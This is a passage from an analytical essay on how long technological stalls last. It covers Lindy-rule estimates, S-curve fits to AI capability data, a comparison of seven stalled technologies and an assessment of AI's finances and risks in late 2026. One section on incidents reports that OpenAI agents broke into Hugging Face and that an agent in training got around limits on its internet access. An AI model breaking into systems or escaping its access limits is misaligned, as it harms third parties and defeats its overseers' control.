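Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows how this can happen even if nothing about the trend changes as it ages. Suppose a stall has the same chance of ending every year, but nobody knows the chance, and every rate from zero to some maximum *K* is equally likely. Averaging over those rates, the chance that the stall lasts at least *t* years is

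(1 − *e*^(−*Kt*)) / (*Kt*),

which soon becomes almost exactly 1/(*Kt*). The chance that a stall already *t* years old lasts another *s* years is then 1/(*K*(*t* + *s*)) divided by 1/(*Kt*), or *t*/(*t* + *s*). The chance that it ends within *s* years is therefore

*s*/(*t* + *s*).

In this model, a long stall is evidence that the yearly chance of ending it was low from the start, not that the stall became harder to end over time. Laplace's rule of succession, applied earlier to the AI winters, is the same calculation done one trial at a time.

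In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander applies the rule to progress in AI. He dates the era of scaling from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and gives a 22% chance, or 2/(7 + 2), that it will end within two years. By the same rule, the chance that it will end within ten years is 10/17, or 59%. But these figures depend heavily on the starting date. If the present trend began with OpenAI's first reasoning model in September 2024, it is about two years old and the 22% becomes 50%. The trend could also end with progress speeding up instead of stalling.

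The rule also applies to stalls. No airline has flown passengers faster than sound since 2003, so the chance that this 23-year stall ends within ten years is 10/33, or about 30%.

These figures depend on which version of the rule is used. Alexander states it as an average, as did the mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot, who named the rule and wrote that a career continues "on the average" for as long as it has already lasted. In the version that gives 22%, the median remaining life equals the age, and the average is infinite. Ord shows that the two versions are incompatible. If the average equals the age, the chance that something of age *t* survives another *s* years is (*t*/(*t* + *s*))², so AI's trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years and the supersonic stall has a 51% chance of ending within ten.

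The AI Impacts review has too little data to show which version is better. Seven of its plateaus lasted at least 23 years. Three of them ended within the next ten years, three lasted longer, and the outcome for tractors is unknown because the data end in year 30. Six known outcomes are too few to distinguish a 30% chance of ending from a 51% chance. If plateaus instead ended at a constant rate, with the corrected average length of 25 years, a stall of any age would have a 33% chance of ending within the next ten years.

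All these versions assume that nothing is known about the trend except its age. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, makes this point against the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had popularised the same formula. Gott argued that an observer is unlikely to arrive at a special moment, so anything observed is equally likely to be at any point in its life. Caves agrees that this holds before the observer learns the thing's age, but says that afterwards a forecast depends on how long such things usually last. Gott's formula is correct only if lifetimes have no typical scale.

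Gott's formula gives any dog an even chance of living to twice its present age. In 1999 Caves found six dogs older than ten among his department's pets and offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that it would not live that long. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

Technologies often have known time scales, such as the years it takes to build a reactor or finish a set of noise rules. A forecast for supersonic flight should therefore give more weight to the FAA's timetable and Boom's engine than to the 23-year figure. The rule is least useful just after a stall begins. One year into an AI stall, it would give a 91% chance (10/11) of recovery within ten years. This is partly because the rule counts every brief pause as a stall, whereas the shortest plateau in the AI Impacts review lasted five years.

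### S-curves fitted to AI progress

Another approach is to look for signs of a slowdown in the data. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for software tasks, using 15 leading models from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). An S-curve grows fastest halfway to its ceiling, and their fit put that point at 6 June 2025. The S-curve fitted better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340.

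Ge and colleagues called their curve a plausible alternative and did not claim that AI had stalled. They warned that its error is not really comparable with METR's, because METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives less weight to the largest values. They also tested their curve only on the data they used to fit it, which can be misleading. One of the six laws that Nagy and colleagues tested fitted past costs well but forecast later ones so badly that they dropped it from the comparison.

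The next models were far above the curve. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, two months after the supposed turning point, and its time horizon was 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table. If the June level was lower than that and was half the curve's ceiling, the ceiling was below about seven hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) shows Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours and the later Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The old exponential was also too low, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5's level would have given about six and a half hours in February.

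Turning points are hard to find in advance because the early part of an S-curve is almost identical to an exponential. If *h* is the present level, *L* the ceiling and *r* the initial growth rate, the growth rate at any moment is

*r*(1 − *h*/*L*).

On a logistic curve, the proportional growth rate is 1% below its initial value at 1% of the ceiling and 10% below it at 10%. Ordinary variation between models can easily hide slowdowns that small. The rate falls to half its initial value only at the curve's midpoint, and METR's measured doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete has been getting shorter.

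Alexander gives other examples of forecasters who predicted a levelling off too early. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would stabilise in countries where they kept falling. Year after year, forecasters expected new solar installations to level off, but they kept growing. He picked these examples because the forecasts failed, so they don't show how often such forecasts are wrong. Anyone who predicted in the early 1960s that airliner speeds would level off would have been right.

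The part of Ge and colleagues' argument that is more likely to hold up explains how the trend could end. They model AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for training it to reason step by step. They estimate that the first reached its inflection point in November 2024 and that the second would do so in June 2026. They prove that a product of such curves keeps growing rapidly as long as new ones start while old ones flatten, and levels off once the last one flattens. On this view, past exponential growth shows that breakthroughs have arrived often enough so far, but gives no information about when the next will come.

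If time horizons have begun to level off, METR's graph may not show it promptly. In May 2026 METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks because too few of them were long. A model with a true time horizon of 20 hours could get about the same result as one with a time horizon of 40 hours.

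## What separated the stalls that ended from those that did not

How long a stall has lasted is a poor guide to when it will end, but its causes may be a better one. People have blamed particular stalls on drag, oil prices, protesters, accidents and Congress. A cause is useful for forecasting if it was present in the four ongoing stalls and absent from the three that ended, or the other way round. The table compares the seven cases on eight features, as they stood during each stall. Fusion counts as ongoing because nobody has beaten the tokamak records of the 1990s.

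| Feature | Supersonic flight | Fission | Fusion | Crewed lunar flight | Electric cars | Launch costs | Gene therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | open | open | open | open | ended | ended | ended |
| Physical penalty that grows with performance | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Unit cost | too few built | rose | nothing sold | flat or rising | too few built | flat | little sold |
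| Large units, few built | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | partly | no |
| State as main buyer | yes | varied | yes | yes | no | yes | partly |
| Cheaper substitute that is good enough | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Serious accidents or strict rules | yes | yes | no | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Skills and suppliers lost | partly | yes | no | yes | yes | no | partly |
| Missing part that another industry was improving | no | no | partly | partly | yes | partly | partly |

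Many of these entries are judgement calls, especially where the entry is "partly".

### Physical penalties

In six of the seven cases, physics makes each gain in performance harder than the last. Concorde faced extra drag above the speed of sound. A tokamak loses heat faster the more its operators heat it. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Fusion Power*, fusion will always have a much lower power density than fission, so a fusion reactor has to be larger and costlier than a fission reactor of the same output. A rocket must carry the fuel it will burn later, which is why a Saturn V could lift 140 tonnes to low orbit but send only about 45 towards the Moon. An electric car must carry its battery, so part of each added kilowatt-hour goes into moving the added weight. In gene therapy, treating more tissue takes a larger dose, which provokes a stronger immune reaction.

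Three of those six stalls ended, while the stall in fission, which has no comparable penalty, did not. The penalty therefore does not distinguish the stalls that ended from those that did not. It may matter more whether engineers can replace the part that determines how severe the penalty is. Carmakers replaced lead-acid batteries with lithium-ion ones, and gene therapists replaced the adenovirus with safer viruses. Aircraft designers have found no comparable way to reduce supersonic drag.

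### Unit costs

Four of the technologies had too few sales during their stalls to show a cost trend. Of the other three, fission became more expensive in most countries, while the costs of lunar flights and rocket launches stayed roughly flat or rose. The stall in launch costs is the only one of these three that ended, and because it was defined by cost, falling costs can't explain why it ended. Gene therapy recovered even though some treatments cost millions of dollars per patient.

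Battery prices in consumer electronics were more informative than the prices of electric cars. Lithium-ion cells got cheaper for about 17 years in camcorders, phones and laptops before Tesla put them in a car in 2008.

### Size, numbers and the speed of design cycles

Unit size comes closest to separating the two groups. All four stalls that have not ended involve large, expensive units that companies or governments built in small numbers or, for reactors, in many different designs. Airlines flew 14 Concordes, and nine Apollo crews went to the Moon. Electric cars and gene therapy doses, whose stalls ended, are small by comparison.

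There is a theoretical reason to expect this. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, a paper that a journal published in 2011, model a technology as a set of components in which changing one also changes the cost of *d* − 1 others. At each attempt, an inventor picks a component at random, draws new random costs for it and the components that depend on it, and keeps the change only if their total cost falls. In the simplest version, the chance that *d* new costs add up to less than the present cost *C* is proportional to *C*^*d*, and the average saving from a success is proportional to *C*. Cost therefore falls at a rate proportional to *C*^(*d*+1), and after many attempts *t* it follows

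*C* ∝ *t*^(−1/*d*).

Halving the cost takes 2^*d* times as many attempts, which is twice as many if the components are independent (*d* = 1), 8 times if *d* is 3, and 1,024 times if *d* is 10. If attempts grow in line with production, a *d* of 3 gives a learning rate of about 20%, which is common in manufacturing. In the long run, this rate depends on the number of links between components, not on the number of components.

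In the model, components can also differ in how many others they affect. The component that is slowest to improve then eventually accounts for most of the cost, so the total cost stays flat for long periods and drops sharply when someone improves that component. The electric car and its battery resemble this version of the model. But real engineers do not work at random, and they can redesign a product to remove the links between components, which the model does not allow. McNerney and colleagues proposed a way to test the model but did not carry it out.

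Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, tried a rougher test on 27 technologies whose performance improved by 3% to 65% a year. They took the 100 most-cited patents for each technology and counted six words that tend to appear where one part of a design interferes with another, such as "prevent", "fail" and "overcome". Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for about 31% of the variation. Aircraft had the highest count, which fits the long stall in airliner speed. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that the words are an imprecise measure, especially for technologies whose patents seldom use them.

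Unit size is easier to measure than links between parts. *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) compares energy technologies that come in small, cheap units, such as solar panels, with those that come in large, expensive ones, such as power stations. Unit size accounts for about a third of the variation in their learning rates. The fit is equally good when the paper counts units instead of capacity, which removes the savings from building bigger. Across 350 electricity projects, the risk of cost overruns tended to rise with size for nuclear, other thermal and hydroelectric plants, but to fall for solar and wind farms, which builders enlarge by adding identical units.

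Sweerts, Detz and van der Zwaan (2020), in *Evaluating the Role of Unit Size in Learning-by-Doing of Energy Technologies*, found a weaker link between unit size and learning rate among 41 energy technologies. Each tenfold reduction in size was associated with a learning rate about 1.5 percentage points higher, and size accounted for only 22% of the variation. They warn that researchers calculate learning rates in ways that are hard to compare. Even so, a small difference in the rate matters after many doublings of cumulative production. After 20 doublings, cost falls to about 10% of its starting level at a learning rate of 11%, and to about 2.4% at 17%.

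Nuclear power is an outlier in Wilson and colleagues' data, with costs that rose much faster than its size would suggest. Cars are another outlier. They are fairly small but took a long time to spread because they needed roads and changes in how people lived. The electric car also had to wait for charging points, and it stalled for about a century despite its small size.

Rockets are the hardest case to place because they are large, yet the stall in launch costs ended. *How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) argues that SpaceX escaped the usual problems of large projects by repeating and upgrading a standard design. It compares 181 NASA missions with 22 by SpaceX and finds that NASA took an average of 82 months from the decision to build to the first successful launch, while SpaceX took 49. SpaceX upgraded the Falcon 9 in 2013, 2015 and 2018, while NASA launched the SLS only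 twice in its first four years of flight. *Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) had already argued for fast, modular projects over slow, bespoke ones, which it calls "dumb" and very common.

Ansar and Flyvbjerg's most striking figures require more caution. NASA's missions cost 90% more than planned on average, and SpaceX's only 1.1% more, but they measured NASA against its own early estimates and SpaceX against its contract prices. A fixed-price contract largely keeps the customer's bill from rising even if the builder's costs do. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge that this probably favours SpaceX, but argue that the gap is too wide for the difference in method to explain. Many of NASA's missions were also one-off scientific spacecraft, which are harder to standardise than launches.

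Design cycles in fusion can be fast even on a large machine. Physicists at the National Ignition Facility raised its gain mainly by changing the targets and laser pulses between shots, without building a new laser. The laser power plant described in *In transition* (Morrow, 2026) would use about ten targets a second, or more than 800,000 a day, so factories would have to mass-produce them. The rest of the plant would still be large and complicated.

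Tang et al. estimate from the size, complexity and need for customisation of fusion plants that their learning rate will be 2% to 8%, compared with the 8% to 20% that cost projections usually assume. At 20%, halving the cost would take about 3 doublings of production, or roughly 9 times as many plants. At 8% it would take about 8 doublings, or roughly 320 times as many, and at 2% it would take 34 doublings, which is infeasible. These estimates are uncertain because complexity and customisation are hard to measure. Abhishek Malhotra and Tobias Schmidt used both to explain why costs fell at different rates in 12 low-carbon technologies, according to IIT Delhi, where Malhotra works, but they write in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation* that researchers still need a systematic way to measure either.

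### State buyers and private ones

When one government is the only customer, a single budget decision can end a programme, as happened to Apollo. Governments also paid for Concorde and for almost all fusion research until recently. Private buyers mattered much more in the recovery of electric cars.

Fission weakens the pattern. Reactor costs rose both in the United States, where dozens of utilities, many of them private, ordered reactors, and in France, where one state-owned company did. Governments also helped end all three stalls that ended. Public agencies and charities kept gene therapy research alive after companies left, and Chinese subsidies helped create the market for electric cars. The American government was the main customer for American rockets both during the stall and when SpaceX ended it.

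NASA switched to fixed-price contracts, which gave SpaceX a reason to cut costs. Ansar and Flyvbjerg credit NASA with this decision and write that SpaceX "owes its very existence" to NASA's contracts. Who the buyer was therefore does not separate the stalls that ended from those that did not, though how the buyer pays may matter.

### Cheaper substitutes

All four technologies that are still stalled had a cheaper rival that was good enough for most customers. Airlines had the 747, utilities had coal and gas and later wind and solar, and scientists had robotic probes. Fusion would have to compete with every existing source of electricity. The electric car also had such a rival, the petrol car, but its stall ended anyway.

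How long a stall lasts seems to be more closely related to whether the technology has a substitute. The five stalls with a good substitute have lasted between 30 and about 100 years. Rockets had no substitute for putting satellites into orbit, and their launch costs stalled for 20 to 42 years, depending on the measure. Gene therapy, which had no rival for many of the diseases it targeted, recovered in 13 to 18 years. The ranges overlap, but there is a plausible reason for the link. A substitute takes away the customers who would have paid for the next design, and their money helps improve the substitute instead. The petrol car benefited from this for most of a century, until lithium-ion batteries, subsidies and emission rules together weakened its advantage over the electric car.

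### Accidents and regulation

Accidents and regulation, two popular explanations for long stalls, do a poor job of explaining which stalls ended. Gene therapy is the clearest case of deaths and regulators stopping a technology, since the FDA suspended about 30 trials in 2003, yet it recovered fastest. Fusion has had no comparable accident and little regulatory restraint, but its tokamak records have stood for about 30 years. Two Space Shuttle crews died, in 1986 and 2003, during or near the end of the stall in launch costs, and a Falcon 9 broke up in flight in June 2015, six months before the version that ended the stall first flew.

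Accidents also often came too late to have caused the stalls. Pan Am and TWA dropped Concorde months before its Soviet rival crashed at Paris, and decades before Concorde's only fatal accident. American reactor orders had stopped before Three Mile Island. Regulation mostly favored electric cars, because California tried to force carmakers to sell them.

Accidents may still make a stall worse when engineers cannot act on what they learn. After the leukaemia cases in Paris, researchers identified how the viral vector had caused them and built safer ones for later trials. After Three Mile Island, regulators demanded changes to half-built plants, which delayed them and added years of interest. In this explanation, the speed of the design cycle matters more than the accident itself. The ban on supersonic flight over land probably shrank the market too, but it cannot explain why the other three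 open stalls have lasted so long.

### Lost skills and suppliers

NASA had to reopen an engine factory and relearn how to make heat shields, and Western reactor builders struggled after long gaps between projects. South Korea and China kept building reactors and built them faster, so skills seem to matter within a technology.

The loss of skills does not reliably separate the stalls that ended from those that did not. Most electric car makers had gone out of business by the mid-1920s, a more complete loss than in any of the other cases. This did not stop the recovery, because modern electric cars depend on batteries and electronics that engineers in other industries knew how to make. Fusion laboratories kept their physicists and suppliers and still did not beat the old tokamak records. Losing skills is also partly a result of a stall, because companies close factories when orders stop. It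 can make a restart slower and more expensive, as it did for lunar flight, without having caused the stall.

### A missing part from another industry

Batteries held back electric cars until electronics companies improved them for their own customers. None of the other recoveries fits this pattern as closely. SpaceX used manufacturing methods from other industries, but no single component had been holding rockets back. Gene therapy researchers did most of the work themselves, with some help from HIV research.

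Under a loose definition of outside help, all three stalls that ended had some, but so do some that continue. Tokamak builders now have better superconducting tape, which manufacturers first developed largely for other electrical equipment. Lunar programmes may benefit from rockets that SpaceX developed with money from satellite launches. Boom is trying to do something similar by selling its engine core for power generation before its airliner exists. Fission has no obvious equivalent, since most of the rise in the cost of American reactors came from engineering, supervision and construction work on site.

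This feature is therefore a possible reason for a stall to end, but a stall without it may also end. It is also hard to recognise in advance. In 1990, the year before Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries, few people could have named the part that would revive the electric car.

### Smil's three groups of failed inventions

Vaclav Smil's 2023 book *Invention and Innovation* sorts failed inventions into three groups. Hoopla, a digital library service, lists his examples. Airships, nuclear fission and supersonic flight failed to dominate as promised. Leaded petrol, the pesticide DDT and chlorofluorocarbons turned out to be disastrous. Travel in vacuum tubes, cereals that make their own nitrogen fertiliser, and nuclear fusion have been promised but not yet delivered.

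Smil groups technologies by outcome, not by cause. He puts fission, which supplies about 9% of the world's electricity, with supersonic airliners, which no longer fly. Separating both from fusion makes sense, because a technology that has never worked needs a different kind of progress from one that has lost its customers. But the grouping gives little help in predicting a revival. Publishers Weekly's review of *Invention and Innovation* describes the disappointments as inventions that seemed poised to dominate their markets, "only to disappear". The electric car fit that description in 1990, before its revival.

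Physics World's review, *exercising caution in the face of techno optimism*, reports that fission and supersonic flight will probably never live up to their promise. That prediction may be right, but the electric car shows that a long absence from the market is weak evidence for it. The Washington Free Beacon's review, *Dude, Where’s My Flying Car?*, criticizes the book as "so determined to find failed hype". The four open stalls in the table also come from a search for failures, which will find them.

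### Too many features for seven cases

With seven cases and eight features, some feature was likely to separate the groups by luck. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each case had a given feature. There are 128 possible results for seven cases, and 16 of them separate the open stalls from the ended ones with at most one exception. The chance for a single feature is therefore 1 in 8. For eight independent features, the chance that at least one does this well is

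1 − (7/8)^8 ≈ 66%.

Unit size separates the two groups just as well if rockets count as large. The better reason to take it seriously is that larger units also go with slower learning among the dozens of energy technologies that Wilson and colleagues and Sweerts and colleagues studied, most of which were not chosen for having stalled. But learning here means how fast costs fall, and a technology whose costs fall slowly need not stall.

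The features also depend on one another. Large units are too expensive for most private buyers, so the buyers are often governments, which order few. Factories with few orders close, and their workers take other jobs. Seven cases cannot show which of these links matters most, because the features tend to occur together.

The entries were written with hindsight, which makes it easy to find outside help in the stalls that ended and overlook it in the others. SPARC is a fairer test because its result is still unknown. If it passes a gain of 1 and other tokamaks follow, fusion will become a second exception to the pattern in unit size and another case of a stall that ended with a part from outside the field.

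## Which of these features AI shares

The table gives AI's position on each of the eight features in December 2026 and the earlier cases with the same entry. AI has not stalled, so its entries describe an industry that is still growing. A stall would change some of them, since companies lose skills and suppliers only after orders stop.

| Feature | AI | Cases with the same entry |
|---|---|---|
| Physical penalty that grows with performance | yes | all except fission |
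| Unit cost | falls | none |
| Large units, few built | partly | launch costs |
| State as main buyer | no | electric cars |
| Cheaper substitute that is good enough | partly | gene therapy |
| Serious accidents or strict rules | partly | crewed lunar flight, launch costs |
| Skills and suppliers lost | no | fusion, launch costs |
| Missing part that another industry was improving | partly | fusion, crewed lunar flight, launch costs, gene therapy |

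### Rising costs at the frontier

AI's penalty comes from the scaling law, which makes each step of improvement cost about ten times as much as the last unless chips or algorithms improve.

The best recent figures come from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which disclosed its finances in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of this went on training, research and internal use, about five times as much as in the first half of 2025. This covered many experiments and several models, so it is not the cost of a single step, but it shows how fast the cost of staying at the frontier is rising.

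Electricity is a more literal physical limit. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), connecting a data centre to the grid can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten years in some European hubs. Several American projects therefore plan to generate their own power, and others have signed contracts with nuclear plants.

### Falling prices for a fixed capability

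Once a model has reached a given level of ability, that level quickly gets cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of how the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has changed since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues found that it fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and Emberson and Roodman, of the research group Epoch AI, found an average factor of 13 a year.

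Prices can fall because of competition as well as lower costs, so Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google's AI laboratory, use a more cautious figure for the underlying cost. Each year, hardware gives about 1.5 times as much compute per dollar, and better algorithms cut the compute needed to run a model by a factor of about 3. Together these cut the cost by a factor of 4.5 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 4. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. American reactors, by contrast, became more expensive as utilities built more of them.

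Anthropic's accounts suggest that investors are not simply subsidising its low prices. It had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion running models for customers, which left 85 cents of each dollar. Partner fees and marketing reduced that to 66 cents. Anthropic pays for training its next model out of the remainder, and it still made an operating loss over the six months.

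Genewein and colleagues also describe a trend that could work in the other direction. More advanced systems may need much more compute to run, and customers may need those systems for a large share of useful work. A company that always uses the best model might then pay more even as the price of last year's capabilities falls sharply.

### Giant sites built from identical parts

AI data centres, like reactors, are large, expensive and slow to connect. Their construction can also run late. Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because outside companies building data centres for it had fallen behind, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026).

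But most of the money spent on a data centre goes on equipment that factories make in large numbers. The cloud company Oracle delivered more than 300,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, in a single quarter, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Builders enlarge a data centre by adding more of the same racks, as they enlarge a solar farm by adding panels. A data centre's risk of cost overruns probably lies between a solar farm's and a nuclear plant's, because its building, cooling and power supply depend on the site.

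AI models have short design cycles. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, releases a major model about every six months, so it can try many more ideas in a decade than a rocket or reactor builder can. That pace depends on access to chips. Moonshot warned that its cycle could stretch to more than a year if it lost the computing power it rents abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* (2026).

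### Many customers, but a few companies paying for the build-out

No single government could end AI development by cutting a budget, the way Congress and the White House ended Apollo. Nearly 12,000 organisations each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 of them paid at least $1 million. In a survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none planned to cut the AI budget and 73% expected to raise it, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). The survey ran between May and July, before the autumn's fall in share prices.

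Far fewer companies pay for the data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, plan to invest up to $828 billion in total in 2026, based on their latest results (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). These five companies' boards could therefore slow AI down a great deal, and they watch the same markets and each other.

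These companies also depend on a handful of AI laboratories as customers. Anthropic has signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over about a decade, though some are conditional. OpenAI has signed up for about $750 billion by 2030. Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an estimated $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its annualised second-quarter revenue. Concorde's makers had only non-binding options from the airlines, whereas AI's suppliers have contracts. But the laboratories that signed those contracts rely on customers who have promised much less. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

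Competition gives AI some protection that lunar flight did not have. If one laboratory failed, several others in the United States and China would still be training models, and its customers could switch to them within weeks. When NASA stopped landing astronauts on the Moon, no other organization could continue the landings.

### Cheaper substitutes

In most jobs, AI competes mainly with human workers, who usually cost more. The newest models compete more closely with older or smaller ones, which keep getting cheaper. Concorde similarly competed with the 747, which came from the same industry and suited most passengers. Moonshot's cheaper Kimi K3 model set off a fall in AI shares in July, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026).

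OpenAI may have met this problem in the autumn. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, though it had reported annualised revenue of $50 billion for September.

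Two flat months at one company are weak evidence. OpenAI had also fallen behind Anthropic in coding tools, so some customers may have wanted a better model from another company. Genewein and colleagues add that some buyers, such as companies defending their networks against attackers who use AI, will always need the best models.

### Incidents, pauses and resistance to data centres

Safety incidents have already interrupted training. OpenAI acknowledged in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). On 20 September an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all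 other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Anthropic also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its filing.

These pauses lasted weeks or months, and OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 in the autumn. Laboratories also have little reason to pause for long on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A government would probably have to impose a longer halt, as the FDA did with gene therapy trials in 2003.

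American rules have so far slowed Chinese AI developers more than American ones. In the autumn the US Commerce Department tightened limits on Chinese developers' use of advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and one of those developers, Z.AI, fell behind schedule on its next flagship model.

In the United States, opposition focuses on data centres' use of electricity, the strain they put on local supplies and the cost of new power lines. In a 57–43 vote on 30 September, the Senate blocked a bill that would have made large data centres pay more of that cost. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, which could bring more scrutiny, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. Key4biz sees the election as a demand for stricter rules and more local say over new projects.

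This opposition could delay data centres and make them more expensive. But a company can build in another state or country and serve the same users, although many places now have long waits for power, so the opposition is not much like the ban on supersonic flight over land.

### Skills, suppliers and chips

AI has lost no skills or suppliers, and its knowledge is easier to keep than that of the Saturn V's builders, who left much of theirs unrecorded. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy exactly. Researchers publish many of their methods, and some companies release whole models for download. But laboratories keep their best models and much of their training know-how secret, so some of this could still be lost if a company went bankrupt.

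Suppliers are a weaker point. Buyers have reserved nearly all the memory for AI systems that manufacturers expect to make in 2027 and 2028, and Chinese chip factories cannot keep up with domestic demand. If spending collapsed, these shortages would ease, but some suppliers might not survive.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, first developed graphics processors, now AI's most important component, for video games. Gamers paid for the early generations, as camcorder buyers paid for lithium-ion batteries, but that outside funding has mostly ended. In the quarter to October 2026, data centres brought in $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in reported revenue, or 93%. No other group of customers could pay for new AI chips on that scale. Phones and ordinary computers would still pay for some improvement in how factories make chips, and Genewein and colleagues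 note that compute per dollar has improved for six decades, most of them before anyone trained large AI models.

### The November 2026 fall in AI shares

Nvidia reported those results on 17 November. Revenue was up 103% from a year earlier and 20% from the previous quarter, yet its share price fell 26% in the month to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Shares Lose 26% Through Nov. 28 as Market Reassesses Valuation* (2026). On 20 November the shares were 49% below their highest price of the past year. The median fall in Gildea's historical busts was 58% over three years, though that figure is for whole industries.

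Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to what investors thought of AI that month, because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November and the board reinstated him on 23 November. But the fall had started before he left, and an index of chip companies dropped about 12% on 5 November. Other causes included new tariffs and rising interest rates, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*. Krishna Guha, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, thought the rate rises were not the main cause, though he thought their timing was no coincidence.

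Investors mostly worried that the data centres would not earn back their cost. They could not take reassurance from Nvidia's sales, which measure what companies spend on data centres, not what customers pay to use them. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure earns 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. To cover the data centres that companies have committed to over the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, or about 2.7-fold in all. Without growth, it would cover only 37% of their cost, and with 30% annual growth it would cover 63%.

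Spending plans have barely changed so far. Microsoft's $5 billion cut came from construction delays, and Alphabet, Google's parent, expects a significant rise in 2027. The credit-rating firm Moody's estimates that the five largest American cloud companies and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, could spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, up from over $800 billion in 2026. In October the market researcher TrendForce forecast that nine companies, four of them Chinese, would spend over $1.5 trillion that year (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Some Wall Street analysts have since trimmed their forecasts, but companies that rent out chips still report customers queuing years ahead (Thoelcke, *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, 2026).

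The companies set these plans in late October, before most of the decline, so they cannot show how the companies will respond to it. Amazon, for example, does not report again until February. In a November Bank of America survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

The fall in shares is most likely to affect data centres through borrowing. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, $31.8 billion more than their operations generated. Only Microsoft's operations generated enough to cover its spending. Moody's counts another $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly do not appear in the five companies' debt, including about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that have not yet begun. By 25 November the yield on CoreWeave's bonds had risen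 to almost 18%, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*. Few data centres could earn enough to pay that rate. The largest companies can still raise money. Amazon sold $13 billion of convertible debt at the start of December, and Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering ever.

### What happens to progress if spending stops growing

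If spending stopped growing, one of three sources of growth in *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would disappear. Genewein and colleagues divide this growth into yearly factors of 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms, which multiply to 11.25.

If returns are logarithmic, as Altman's rule has it, every tenfold increase in effective compute is one equal step of progress. The number of steps in a year is then

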